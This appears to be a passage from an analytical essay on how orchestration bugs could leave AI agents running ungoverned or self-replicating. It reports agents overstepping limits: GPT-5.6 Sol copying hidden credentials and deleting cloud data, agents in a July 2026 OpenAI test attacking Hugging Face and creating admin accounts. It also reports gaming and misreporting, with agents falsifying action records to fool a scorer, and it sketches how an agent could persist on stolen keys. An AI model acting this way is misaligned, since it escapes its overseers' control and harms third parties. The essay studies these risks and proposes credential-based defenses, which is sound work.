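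Dantuluri and Sundi then simulated 2,000 handoffs in an invented company with 8,100 possible actions. A subagent that received its parent's whole credential could perform all 8,100. When a program issued a new, narrower credential at each handoff, a subagent could perform 1.5 on average. The first figure follows from the set-up, because the parent's credential covered every action. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles. Still, their account of the defaults fits how Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw pass access down to subagents.

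For orphans, the most useful features of their program are that credentials expire quickly and that revoking a parent's credential also disables its descendants' credentials. Revocation would work like a cascade stop for access, reaching even subagents that no process list shows. Each credential check takes about 2.6 microseconds, which would add almost nothing to the time a model call takes.

An agent with broad access may be able to create things that keep running after it stops. The DN42 agent rented duplicate machines by mistake, and many frameworks let agents schedule later work. A rented server could become the agent's successor if it also had a copy of the agent's instructions, a key and a daily schedule.

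Whether a model would use such access beyond its instructions depends on the model, and some evidence suggests the tendency has grown. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued real coding sessions from inside the company in a simulation, and a monitoring model judged the results. Sol more often did things that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low and hasn't seen Sol do any of this as part of a broader plan.

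One of its examples is close to what an orphan would have to do. When a job on a remote machine couldn't read its files, Sol searched hidden stores of saved logins, copied some of them to that machine and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running but hadn't given permission to move credentials. Sol treated the missing permission as one more obstacle to finishing the task, as did the Codex session that reached its subscription limit and continued on the user's paid keys.

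80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* traces this to how developers train models, rewarding them for solving problems by whatever means they can find. An agent trained this way might take extra computing power to finish its work, without aiming to survive.

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to an accident than Air and colleagues did. They asked agents to keep a busy online service responding within 50 milliseconds. The agents could do this by adding copies of their own service, but the instructions didn't mention copying. Claude Sonnet 4 made no more copies than it needed in any of its ten trials. Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct made too many in all ten. It averaged 6.6 copies, compared with Claude's 2.

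A model that looks safe on average can still occasionally make far too many copies. GPT-4o made too many in only one of ten trials, but the ten trials produced 38 copies in total. If two copies per trial were enough, as Claude's results suggest, that one trial must have produced about 20.

None of these copies would count towards *m*, because they all stayed in the researchers' cluster, where an administrator could remove them together. With ten trials per model, small differences between models may be due to chance, and all the models are from 2025 or earlier. The experiment still shows that an ordinary maintenance job can lead an agent to copy itself without anyone telling it to.

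*Personality Self-Replicators* adds an evolutionary argument. An agent's defining files are plain text that the agent can edit. If copies differ, those that spread best will become more common, so *m* could rise over time. The argument is sound once a line is already growing, but a bug would first have to produce a growing line. At *m* = 0.5, a leftover agent leads on average to only one more agent before its line ends, which leaves selection very few copies to act on.

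Computer worms are a partial precedent for a program spreading far beyond its author's intentions. According to *The rise of Moltbook* (Edwards, 2026), Robert Morris released a self-replicating program in 1988 without intending any damage, and within 24 hours it had infected roughly 10% of all connected computers. But Morris wrote the worm to copy itself, while an orphaned subagent would have to start doing so on its own.

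The most plausible route from an orchestration bug to ungoverned agent activity combines several small faults. Suppose an orphaned subagent has been told to keep trying to upload a report until it succeeds, but the receiving service no longer exists. After 30 days, the subagent's key expires. The activity ends there if the model stops at the error, but a more persistent model might search the machine, find a colleague's key and continue. If it also finds a cloud login, it may move the job to a rented server and schedule it to run hourly, because that seems a sensible way to complete an upload that keeps failing. The attempts would then continue on someone else's account even after the original owner cleans up the old machine.

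### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

The closest real case began during a safety test in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model with some safeguards deliberately turned off. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no route to the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did instead. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them, and from July 8 about 1,200 left each other messages through a shared service meant for installing software. By July 13 they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got into parts of its production systems, mainly hoping to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

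These agents weren't orphans, because their runs were still active and the test software was waiting for their results. Nor was this runaway spawning, since OpenAI had launched the agents itself. But nobody had told them to work together or to attack another company. OpenAI learned of its agents' likely role only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Until then, OpenAI could have stopped the test at any moment, but nobody there knew it needed to, so the activity was ungoverned in practice.

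The agent activity shrank for reasons that had little to do with governance. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same time, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified. METR doesn't know why. The remaining agents had found little that helped them cheat, and Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in a separate run on July 19, using a different internal model, found key material and code that the earlier agents had left in the shared service and used them to regain administrator access. The next day, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and shut down six workloads that models had started. METR's investigation covered events only up to July 13, so the account of the later run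 comes from OpenAI alone.

The simple model leaves out this kind of succession. OpenAI, not the agents of July 12, started the agents of July 19 as part of its normal work, and the new agents got a head start from what the earlier agents had left behind. The same thing had happened on a smaller scale on July 10 and 11, when new batches of agents joined a message board that earlier ones had built. If an organisation keeps launching agents in the same place, a stopped agent can have successors without starting any. The fix is to clear leftover files, accounts and keys before the next launch.

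### What was a bug and what was the models' conduct

Some of the causes were ordinary faults. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from the unsolved group, which makes an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This may be partly because agents with hard tasks worked for longer, and those that ran longer were more likely to join the board.

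A shared login made the early trouble possible, but removing it didn't prevent the attack. OpenAI had given many research jobs the same login so that they could install software. In May, agents began using it to leave each other notes, and in late June, agents used it to gain administrator access. OpenAI removed the login from new jobs on July 5 and 6. Two days later, agents built a new message board without it, using only the minimal permissions needed to install software.

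People decided not to stop the run. On June 27, a security alert led staff to unusual network activity, which they traced to the same hacking test and an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Agents continued to overload the service until it failed on July 4. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed testing on July 7, and the attack began four days later. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't yet know about the message board or understand its importance. The last of the six conditions should therefore include cases where an agent continues because the people who notice it decide that it doesn't matter.

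None of these faults produced an instruction to break into another company. In the transcripts METR read, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of at least one action, apparently to fool the automatic scorer rather than the staff.

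OpenAI attributes much of this to training, which had sometimes rewarded models for using tools and channels in unintended ways. In later experiments with the instructions and software its customers get, the models' tendency to break into outside systems during the test fell, in the best case by a factor of more than 100. If that result holds, the same models would be much less likely to behave this way in an ordinary product, though an orphaned subagent running under custom instructions might not have those protections.

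The outcome depended on both the faults and the models' conduct. If the models had reported that their tasks were impossible, OpenAI would have had a couple of hundred failed tests and a reason to fix the test. Far fewer agents would have looked for another way if every task had been solvable. METR's account has limits because three investigators had six days, relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and let OpenAI redact non-public details. But the main pattern appears in both METR's report and OpenAI's.

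### The weakest link

Replacement is the hardest of the six conditions for a bug to meet, if the replacements must keep running after the original account is lost. A bug can easily leave an agent with a model, money, credentials and an endless task, and the agent may go unnoticed for weeks in a neglected account. The bug can also create thousands of copies of the agent, but they share one owner, and revoking a single key may stop them all.

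An orchestration bug alone could therefore start activity that nobody governs for hours, days or, if it is cheap enough, months. It is unlikely to start a self-sustaining line of agents. That would take a model that searches for other people's credentials when its own stop working, and a machine where it can find some. In the GPT-5.6 examples and the July incident, models did this while pursuing an ordinary goal, so the need to replace credentials is a weaker barrier than it was a year ago.

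That also makes credentials the best place to intervene. If a leftover agent can find only one short-lived key, *m* stays close to zero whatever the model tries. Most of that protection is lost if the agent can find a folder with keys for three providers and a cloud login.

A convincing bug-seeded case would need better records than any of the spawning stories have. They would have to include:

- a log of which agent started which, showing that the parent had ended while the leftover kept working
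- the agents' full instructions, showing that nobody had told them to persist or to copy themselves
- activity that continued under a different key, account or machine after the original had gone
- logs from the model provider or cloud host, since an agent's own transcript can be incomplete or false

The log of parents and children would rule out a forgotten background job, and the instructions would rule out a stunt or a deliberate release. The change of account matters most, because without it the case is just an orphaned agent that nobody has switched off yet. The July incident is much better documented than the others, but its records show that OpenAI launched the agents and that the company's test software was still waiting for their results.

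Model providers are in the best position to look for such a case. They could search for keys that make steady calls even though the owner hasn't logged in for months. They could also check whether the instructions used with a revoked key soon reappear under another customer's key. Neither sign would be proof, since a customer may have moved to a new account, but either would help providers decide which accounts to investigate.

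Researchers could also measure *m* directly instead of waiting for an accident. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of case studies of agents with email accounts and lasting storage, notes that there is little evidence about how agents fail when they run continuously and can change their own infrastructure. An experiment could orphan 300 agents inside a closed network, give some of them impossible tasks, leave spare credentials within reach, and revoke the original key after a day. The number still running on other credentials a day later, divided by 300, would be a first estimate of *m*. If none were still running, the researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such agents leave a successor within a day, at least for that model and set-up.
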